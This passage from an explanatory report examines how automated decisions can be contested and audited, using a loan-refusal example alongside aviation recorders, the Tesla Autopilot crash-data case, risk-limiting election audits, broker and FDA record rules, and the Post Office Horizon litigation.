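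Even a teacher who found a mistake could not easily have it fixed. The system compared teachers with one another, so correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. This design choice had legal consequences. The district could have asked for a system that recalculated one score while holding the comparison group fixed, or it could have postponed dismissals until teachers had checked their data.

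The district settled later that year and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. But the judge had rejected the union's separate argument that the system was too irrational to use at all, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. The case therefore supports a right to check a score more strongly than a right to an accurate score.

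### Designing for a challenge from the start

Houston's problems arose long before any teacher complained. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) argues for this reason that the ability to contest a decision is a requirement at every stage of a system's life, an approach Almada calls "contestability by design". The minimum, as quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), is that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". Including third parties would let a debt adviser appeal on behalf of someone who finds the process too difficult.

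According to Lyons and colleagues, Almada also suggests involving a representative sample of affected people in the design. A teacher who took part might have warned the bank's programmer about unpaid summer months and spared hundreds of people an appeal. But Almada warns that human intervention can introduce biases, so adding people does not necessarily improve the process.

Alfrink and colleagues turned the research into a framework with five system features and six practices for developers. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to control decisions, explanations, ways to request a review, and tools for outside scrutiny. One possible safeguard is a second system, run by another organisation, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person. The practices range from consulting affected people early to monitoring the system after release. *Contestable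 Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that the framework lacks validation and ready-to-use examples, so it is better treated as a list of options than as a tested method.

Views differ on what contestability requires. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which listed contestability as a principle. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it should protect individuals, and they tended to want the same processes for challenging AI decisions as for human ones. Most submissions came from companies and academics, and Lyons and colleagues caution that few reflected the views of the people most exposed to automated decisions.

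Researchers also disagree about how much of the challenge itself software could handle. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* proposes systems that explain their outputs in a dialogue and assess the grounds a person gives for contesting them. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, regards the right to contest as a right to argue about the substance of one's case and get an answer to that argument, which is more than a right to human intervention or to a general objection.

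The two ideas are partly compatible. A language model could read the applicant's letter, identify her complaint about missing pages and confirm that the file is four pages short. It could also give her a draft answer within a minute, when a person might take three weeks. But if she argues that the bank should not count unpaid summer months at all, she is asking the bank to change its policy. Someone responsible for that policy has to answer, and Article 22 entitles her to human intervention however good the software's answers are.

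### Reviewing the whole process

Explaining a model can draw attention away from the source of a problem. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often originate outside the model, for example in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people using it. They draw on English administrative law, in which courts can review how a public body reached a decision, from its beginnings to its consequences. Their approach, reviewability, divides automated decision-making into stages and identifies the records each stage needs so that someone can review it later.

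In the loan example, the first stage would include the bank's reasons for buying the software, and the next would include the vendor's tests. The records of the decision would cover her data, the score and anything a loan officer did. The last stage would cover her complaint and whatever the bank changed in response. A reviewer could then find out that the vendor had never tested the software on teachers, which an explanation of one score would not reveal.

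Cobbe and colleagues don't recommend recording everything, because too much information, or information in an unsuitable form, can hide what matters. They also object to making the public responsible for understanding models when people often have no choice about whether a model assesses them. A regulator or court may be a better audience for most of the records.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) adds that explanations given after a decision can create a false impression that the affected person had control over it. If the bank tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan, people may blame her for earning too little instead of asking whether the rule was reasonable. The argument is mainly conceptual, but it gives designers a reason to put the appeal route next to the explanation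 instead of offering only advice on how to qualify next time.

### What *Record Sufficiency* requires of a record

Reviewability leaves open what the record of a single decision should look like. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes an answer for cases where the facts or rules leave room for doubt. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step between them. People then read too much into the outcome. Someone who sees the label "irregular" might assume that the customer has an insecure job, when the label only reflects how one bank treats unpaid months.

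A sufficient record must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to use it in four ways:

- **Explain:** find out why the decision-maker reached this result.
- **Bound:** see what the result does and does not justify.
- **Re-derive:** work through the decision again, or see exactly why that is impossible.
- **Challenge:** identify what to dispute and where to take the dispute.

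Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. A question belongs on the list if leaving out its answer makes at least one use impossible. The table applies the questions to the teacher with no summer pay.

| Question | Possible answer | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The language model proposed the label "irregular" | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The policy asks for "reasonably steady" income, which needs interpretation | Explain, bound |
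| Which material did the decision rest on? | Twelve monthly bank statements | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | The vendor's software, with the bank's authority | Explain, challenge |
| Which rule applied, and how? | No month may fall more than 30% below the average, and July and August did | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | "Irregular", for this loan application only | All four |
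| What does the result not establish? | That the teacher's job is insecure | Bound |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The statements are complete and the rule remains in force | Bound, challenge |
| Can someone re-derive it? | Yes, by repeating the 30% calculation | Re-derive |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Proof of a yearly salary, sent to the bank's review team | Challenge |

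A record can be sufficient even if the decision it describes is wrong. The teacher's record would show that the bank had applied its 30% rule correctly but that the rule made no sense for a school salary, so she would know to challenge the rule.

### Testing for empty and false records

Brandes tested how much of this a program can check. The test started with a schema, a machine-readable template that lists the fields a record must have and the type of data in each. Brandes wrote three fictional records, about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 variants of these records, each with one deliberate defect.

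| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required section or property is missing | 51 | 51 |
| A field that should answer one of the questions is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record conflict, such as a rule citing evidence that the record does not list | 30 | 0 |

The schema accepted even a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the questions were empty. Three further checks, for required fields, empty answers and contradictions, caught the remaining 113 variants. Brandes designed these checks and the defects together, so the perfect result does not show how well the checks would work on real records. The schema alone caught 51 of the 164 variants, but that share depends on how many defects of each kind Brandes chose to include, so it is not a real detection rate either.

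Two other fictional records passed every check. In one, Brandes falsely wrote that everyone had agreed on a disputed label. Only a comparison with another record, such as the log of the annotators' votes, could expose this. The other truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. The record is meant to let a careful reader find such a mistake by repeating the steps.

The schema's own five example records passed the checks, but their sections on how to challenge the decision used identical text for five unrelated fields. Software can detect a blank section, but a person has to read the text to notice that "contact the responsible reviewer" would be useless to someone who does not know who that is.

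### What 25 real statements left out

Brandes then looked at real decisions made under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires hosting services to give users reasons when they restrict posts or accounts, and online platforms must also send a version of those reasons to a public database. The database template has fields for full answers to four of the ten questions: the material, the decision-maker, the rule and the result. It allows partial answers to two more. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the result depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it or how to challenge it.

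The missing appeal route is less alarming than it looks because the Act requires platforms to include information about redress in the statement they send to the user. Brandes examined only the public versions of these statements, which are meant for researchers and the public, who do not usually file the appeals.

The sample contained one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Pinterest. All 25 named the decision-maker and the restriction. But in 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the template has a field for this. When the explanation had to include a specific fact about the item, the number without one rose to 24. The exception was a statement about a browser extension that requested two named permissions it did not use. One platform had filled in the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

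The evidence is limited. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, but nobody repeated it independently. The sample had only 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, while the database listed more than 4.7 billion. Brandes also wrote the schema, the questions, the fictional records and the checks. No study has tested whether people with a sufficient record challenge decisions more successfully than people with an ordinary one.

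### How often do people appeal, and how often do they win?

Most people who could appeal a decision do not. In US Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, doctors often need the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, leaving about 2.8 million unappealed, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

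The success rate does not mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because the doctor adds a document that was missing the first time. The figures also combine denials by people and by software. Still, if more than about 11% of the unappealed denials were wrong, those errors would outnumber the ones reversed on appeal.

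Appeals against social media platforms also succeed often. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Many of these were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Its rulings do not bind the platforms, so a platform may not restore a post even if the user wins.

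In an older survey, Myers West asked 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. *Designing for Contestation* reports that some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Lyons and colleagues report that many of those who did appeal also had trouble, including missing instructions and appeals that got no response.

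A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that a system works well, and a bank that waits for complaints will miss many of its errors. It could have reviewers re-examine a random sample of undisputed refusals. If they checked 400 and found 40 mistakes, the bank could estimate that 10% of such refusals were wrong, give or take three percentage points. Whenever an appeal succeeded, the software could also search for other applications with the same fault, such as missing pages, but the bank would have to agree to reopen those cases.

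When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask, which helps people who would otherwise give up. Software could forward rejected loan or benefit appeals in the same way. It could also fill in the appeal form from the applicant's file, so that the applicant only has to explain what is wrong. Making appeals easier would require more reviewers, though. If the share of people who appeal rose from 12% to 48% and the number of staff stayed the same, each reviewer would have a quarter of the time for each case.

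## What do aircraft, cars and other safety-critical systems show?

Airliners carry recorders that run automatically. After an accident, an investigator independent of the airline and the manufacturer reads them. Cars also record crashes automatically, but the manufacturer may control the most useful data. In both industries the equipment has mostly worked, and the failures came where someone had to save, create or hand over a record.

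### Four records of one accident

The law requires airliners to carry two recorders built to survive impact and fire. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversations, radio calls and sounds such as alarms. It runs from when the aircraft powers up until someone cuts the power, overwriting the oldest audio once its memory is full. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, reads the recorders in its own laboratory.

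On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes what happened to four records that could have helped investigators:

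| Record | What it depended on | What investigators got |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Equipment that the law requires, with at least 25 hours of memory | 68 hours of data, including the accident flight |
| Quick access recorder | Equipment that airlines fit by choice | 32 hours of data, including the accident flight |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Equipment that the law requires, plus someone to cut its power within two hours | No audio from the accident flight |
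| Factory record of the plug's removal | A Boeing employee creating it | Nothing, because nobody created it |

The voice recorder worked as designed. It held only two hours of audio, so after the plug came off at 17:12, someone had to cut the recorder's power by about 19:12 to save the sound of the accident. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after an accident, but this crew did not. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called the event "very chaotic" and said a maintenance team reached the recorder at about the two-hour mark, according to the Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024). The final report suggests the delay was longer. The surviving audio begins at 18:31, so the recorder must have kept running until about 20:31.

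Investigators found the cause of the accident without the audio. But they could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the interphone, so they could not say whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

US authorities had tried for two decades to solve this problem with instructions. In 2002 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to require airlines to include the step in their checklists, but the FAA only recommended it. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 in which useful audio was lost in this way. The list leaves out cases where crews saved their recordings, so it can't be used to calculate how often crews fail to save them. In some of the listed cases, the airline reported the incident so late that even a careful crew might have had no reason to act in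 time.

A longer recording removes most of the need to act quickly. In 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a 25-hour recording standard for large commercial aircraft built from 2021, and Europe has the same requirement. The US Congress required 25-hour recorders on airliners built after 16 May 2025 and gave airlines until May 2030 to refit older ones. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, with later deadlines.

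The longer-duration recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, but the owner of an existing aircraft has to buy a whole recorder for about $25,000. The FAA estimated that equipment for all 23,273 existing aircraft would cost $582 million, though the NTSB and a recorder manufacturer thought far fewer aircraft were affected. Adding a proper log to an old lending system might similarly cost a bank more than building one into a new system.

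Pilots and their unions objected that employers could misuse the longer recordings and that crews might speak less openly. The FAA replied that its rules prohibit it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But the agency does not control what airlines do with a recorder once they get it back. Longer recordings preserve more evidence, but the crew's privacy depends on rules that limit how the recordings are used.

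The missing factory record was a more basic failure. Boeing's procedure required staff who opened the plug to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after they closed it. Nobody created one, so no inspection took place, and none of the workers investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. Compliance with the procedure had been a problem for at least ten years. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight and found the FAA's supervision ineffective. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because there was no entry to protect. Investigators had to use other evidence, including a photograph of the closed plug with its bolts missing.

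### Tracing aircraft software from requirement to test

In aviation, traceability also starts before the first flight. DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to develop aircraft software so that others can check it. Aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that software is fit for certification.

Suppose an aircraft has to sound an alarm if it descends below 1,000 feet with its wheels up.

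1. Engineers write this down as a requirement for the software.
2. They divide it into detailed requirements, such as how often to read the altitude and which sensor to use.
3. Programmers write code for each detailed requirement.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements and record the results.

The team documents the links in both directions. Tracing from a requirement to its code and tests reveals anything the team forgot to build or test. Tracing back from a line of code reveals why the line exists. If no requirement explains it, the team has to remove or justify it.

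The amount of work depends on what could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
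| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The alarm should sound when two conditions are true: the aircraft is at low altitude and its wheels are up. Level A requires only three tests for this. The alarm should sound in the test where both conditions are true and stay silent in the two where only one is. An alarm that required ten conditions at once would need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

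DO-178C mainly governs how people work, and a dishonest team could invent the traceability links. The standard has force because an authority can examine the evidence and refuse to certify the aircraft. AI lending systems have no equivalent examination, since many vendors can put a system on the market after assessing it themselves.

A complete chain also cannot correct a bad requirement. MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. It largely did what its designers had specified, but their specification let it push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The crashes support the argument that people must judge whether a requirement is sensible, as well as whether the software meets it.

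### Why a learned model breaks the chain

Suppose a camera system uses a trained model to find the runway. Engineers can require, for example, that the system detect a runway from three miles away in daylight. But they cannot write the detailed requirements that would tell a programmer how to recognise one, which is often why they train a model. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

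The links also fail when traced from the model back to the requirements. An engineer who picks one of the model's five million weights cannot say which requirement it serves, because each weight affects the response to many different images. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help either. The program that runs the model mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph may exercise nearly all of it, and the team could report almost complete coverage without testing a runway in snow.

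More testing cannot easily fill the gap. Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years, and testing would have to start again for a new version of the model.

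EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on its *WG-114* page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Engineers can deal with randomness by making a fixed model repeat its output exactly. Traceability is harder, because even a repeatable model has no documented path from a requirement to each weight.

### Where the aviation standards stand

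EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards organisation, have worked together since 2019 on standards for machine learning in aviation. In 2021 they published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. They are now drafting a standard to fill the gaps, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

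The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such a standard would support. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency published its first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes the work as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains the Article 12 logging duty.

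The first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It includes models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data but leaves generative AI for later, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. When the framework takes effect, it will therefore not initially cover a language model like the one that labelled the loan applicant's income. In September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting its more detailed guidance as a proposed third issue.

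Aviation has so far responded to the loss of traceability by limiting what learned models may do until the industry agrees on a new kind of evidence. Banks began using language models without waiting for such an agreement. A wrong loan refusal does less harm than a plane crash, which justifies lighter requirements, but the model's output is just as hard to trace.

### Crash recorders in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data about speed, braking and seat belts when the car detects a crash. The EU requires recorders in new cars. US rules make them optional, but manufacturers that install one must ensure that it saves a minimum set of data and that a tool for reading it is commercially available. Investigators can then read the data without the manufacturer's help.

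Automated driving also raises the question of whether the driver or the system was in control. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which many countries outside the US apply, therefore requires another recorder, with protection against tampering. It logs when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation covers systems that take over the driving, so driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise at all times, can fall outside it.

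Neither kind of recorder has to save everything the car's cameras saw. That was the information at issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he reached for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

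The car packaged its camera video and other data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. It sent the file to Tesla within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as it normally does. The design created the evidence automatically but left the only easily accessible copy with the company that the victims would later sue.

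The police kept the car's computers but needed help to read them. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that an officer took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The victims' lawyers asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers, did not find the snapshot of that data and concluded that the car had never sent it.

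In 2024 the lawyers got the computers from the police and hired a hacker who had experience with damaged Teslas. Within minutes he found the snapshot in a copy of the computer's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. This was 17 months after the lawyers' first request, and the search succeeded only because the police had kept the hardware and the car had not yet overwritten the deleted file.

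The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had possessed the data all along, but she did not find enough evidence of intent. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the costs it had caused. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. That is compatible with the judge's finding, since someone can delete a file without meaning to hide it from a court.

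The recovered data helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, that is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned him. Without the snapshot, the jury would have had much less evidence about what the car had detected.

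In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting it in July. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

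Courts can therefore impose consequences, but only late and only on evidence that someone finds. In a separate Florida case, a judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that 123,000 pages of test records and related material arrived in July 2025, almost two years after the first order.

Better security could make crash data harder for outsiders to recover. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access to the data and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today. Encryption protects drivers' privacy and makes tampering harder, but if only the manufacturer has the key, everyone else depends on the manufacturer to read the data. The car could instead also encrypt a copy that an accident investigator can open.

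An independent investigator can also clear the manufacturer. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is more credible coming from the NTSB than it would be from Tesla. A bank with a sound lending system would benefit in the same way if an outsider could read its records.

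### What a machine-checked proof covers

Recorders help after something has gone wrong, while formal verification aims to rule out certain failures beforehand. It involves proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. The proof is detailed enough for another program, a proof checker, to verify each step.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core part that controls access to memory and hardware). Proving that its 8,700 lines of code met their specification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a 100,000-line lending system would take about 230 person-years, which a bank is unlikely to pay for.

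Language models are reducing this cost because they are getting better at writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of their best uses and argues that cheaper verification would let people verify much more software. A vendor can also save effort by proving less, since proving that a program has one security property can be much easier than proving that it meets its full specification.

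People can rely on a language model's proofs without trusting the model if a proof checker verifies them. Kleppmann explains that it does not matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely. Reviewers can skip the thousands of lines of proof, but they still have to read the statement being proved.

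That statement can cover fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose the vendor proves that its file converter cannot crash with a memory error, provided that it handles one file at a time and no file is longer than 50 pages. If an applicant uploaded a 64-page file, the bank could not rely on the proof.

A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware works as described. Researchers can remove some of these assumptions, for example by proving the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof, as one of the first major successes of the method. A proof applies to only one version of a program, so an outsider still needs a way to check that the bank runs that version.

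Within these limits, proofs could prevent several of the failures in the loan case. The vendor could prove that its file converter never drops a page or a minus sign, that the software refuses a loan only if the score is 0.80 or below, and that no refusal letter goes out before the log has stored the full record. Each of these requirements is precise enough to write as a formula.

The instruction "Label the income irregular if it is irregular" does not define irregular income. Proving that a language model labels every statement correctly would require a formal definition that gives the right answer for every applicant. If the bank had one, it could program the definition directly and would not need the language model for that judgement. A proof can show that the software ran the model's calculations exactly as specified, but those calculations come from training, and no specification defines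 the correct label for a teacher with no summer pay.

Some narrower properties of a model can be proved. For a small scoring model, the vendor might prove that a higher salary never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. Such a proof would rule out one kind of absurd result for every possible applicant, which testing could not do. It would not show that 0.76 was the right score for this applicant, because that depends on how likely she was to repay.

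## What do voting, finance and the Post Office Horizon case show?

Unlike a plane crash, a wrong election result or a false debt in a shop's accounts can easily go unnoticed because it looks the same as a correct one. People can discover such errors only by comparing the record with other evidence. Paper ballots provide this evidence in elections, and the law requires US brokers and drug companies to keep it. The British Post Office could also have obtained such evidence, but it prosecuted hundreds of people, often without looking for it.

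### Elections that don't depend on trusting software

Suppose a county counts its ballots with scanners, and a software fault gives some of Jones's votes to Smith. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The scanners in such a system could still miscount votes, but if the fault changed the result, there would be evidence of the change.

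A touchscreen machine that keeps votes only in its memory fails this test. If it stores a vote for Jones as a vote for Smith, a recount reads the same false entry. When voters mark paper ballots by hand, officials can count the paper and correct the result without holding a new election. US federal guidelines for voting systems have required software independence since 2021, but states can choose whether to follow them.

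Paper ballots help only if somebody checks them, and counting every one by hand is slow. Several states therefore use risk-limiting audits, which the statistician Philip Stark developed. Officials examine a random sample of ballots and go on to a full hand count unless the sample strongly supports the reported result. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result, so a 5% limit means at least a 95% chance of correcting it.

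Suppose the scanners report 51,000 votes for Smith and 49,000 for Jones, and keep a record of how they read each ballot.

1. Smith leads by 2,000 votes. Misreading a Jones ballot as a Smith ballot adds two votes to the lead, so the scanners must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, if Smith did not really win.
2. In that case, a ballot picked at random has at most a 99% chance of matching its record. The chance that n ballots all match is at most 0.99ⁿ.
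3. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299.
4. Officials fix the scanners' records first, then pick 299 ballots at random, for example by rolling dice in public. If all of them match, the audit ends. In the simplest version, one mismatch leads to a full hand count, though the usual formulas allow for a few.

A state with ten million ballots and the same 2% margin would also need to check only 299. The margin matters much more than the number of ballots cast. If Smith led by 0.2%, officials would have to check about 3,000. The method also needs a record for each ballot. Without these records, officials can only see whether the sample favours Smith, and a common way of doing this takes about 15,000 ballots on average at a 2% margin.

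People can check the ballots without reading the source code, trusting the scanners' manufacturer or knowing why a ballot and its record disagree. In 2020 the presidential contest in Georgia was so close that officials counted about five million ballots by hand. The count confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their first totals.

The audit depends on the paper ballots being accurate. Some voters choose candidates on a screen and a machine prints the ballot. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which such machines changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of voters looked at the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit would have confirmed the false votes. Officials also have to guard the ballots, because an audit can't detect whether someone swapped them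 beforehand.

An election auditor can compare the result with marked ballots, which show what voters wanted. An auditor who samples a bank's loan decisions often has less to compare them with. For example, the auditor can't tell from a teacher's bank statements whether unpaid summers make an income "irregular".

### Broker records that nobody can rewrite

US brokers must keep records of their orders and business messages, many of them for three or six years. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended Rule 17a-4 to allow electronic storage if it was "non-rewriteable" and "non-erasable". Engineers call this WORM storage, for "write once, read many". A broker can use special disks, or ordinary disks with software that prevents a file from being deleted before a set date.

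The SEC amended the rule again in October 2022. Brokers can still use WORM storage, or they can use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. If an employee tried to change the time of an order from 10:02 to 9:58, WORM storage would block the change and preserve the original. An audit-trail system would allow the change, but it must record who made it and when, and must be able to recreate the original. The rule doesn't require a hash chain or any other particular technology.

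The alternative suits brokers' everyday systems, where records have to change. Many firms had kept a separate WORM archive that only regulators needed. The SEC accepted a control that reveals changes instead of one that prevents them, but only because inspectors can demand the audit trail and fine firms that don't have one.

Brokers have broken the rule in several ways. In 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in formats that people could alter. In 2019 staff at JPMorgan's securities business permanently deleted about 47 million messages. They believed an outside vendor had set the archive to block early deletion, but the vendor had not applied the setting to those messages. Investigators in at least 12 inquiries had asked for messages that no longer existed. The SEC fined the firm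 $4 million in 2023.

The largest fines were for messages that never reached an archive. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 firms a combined $1.1 billion, mainly because their staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firms had not kept the messages. Making an archive of company email tamper-proof does not add missing WhatsApp messages to it. The fines don't show how common either problem is, because they cover only what regulators found and chose to pursue.

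Rule 17a-4 applies according to the type of record and doesn't mention AI. If a broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about a trade, the firm has to keep the answer as it would an employee's email. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the instructions and documents the chatbot used to produce the answer. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. These records would fill much of the gap in the loan case, but the report creates no new legal duty.

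### The audit trail that nobody read

Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic records in medicine under 21 CFR Part 11. Companies must use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If a chemist measures a tablet's strength at 88% and later replaces this with 96%, an inspector should be able to see both figures.

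In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including the one on audit trails, while it reconsidered them. Other rules still required companies to keep accurate records of how they made and tested drugs.

An audit trail can't stop falsified results from being used unless someone reviews it in time. In 2005, FDA inspectors found that chemists at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had altered test results so that failing drugs seemed to pass. The laboratory software had kept an audit trail, but the company's quality department had not reviewed it. The trail helped the inspectors, but only after the drugs had reached patients. The company recalled all its products and went bankrupt.

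Part 11 refers to "operator entries and actions", which fits AI awkwardly. If a language model drafts a test report and a chemist accepts it with one click, a company could treat the text as the chemist's entry. The trail would then show her name and the time but not which model wrote the draft. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency asked drug developers, in non-binding joint principles, to document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace them.

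A European draft from July 2025 is stricter about AI in drug manufacturing. For critical tasks, it allows only models that no longer change and always give the same output for the same input, and it says companies should not use language models. The draft takes the same approach as aviation regulators, limiting what learned models may do rather than relying on a log of what they did.

### The faults in Horizon

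In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of them. A subpostmaster regularly counted the branch's cash and compared it with the amount Horizon showed. If Horizon showed £20,000 and the safe held £12,000, the branch had a shortfall of £8,000. No one could tell from the two totals alone whether the money had been stolen or miscounted, or whether a software fault had made it appear missing.

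A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and the High Court (2019) examined the system in detail. According to a summary by the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the court considered whether Horizon was "robust", whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, and whether anyone could access those accounts remotely. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that bugs could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the faults and the years they affected branches.

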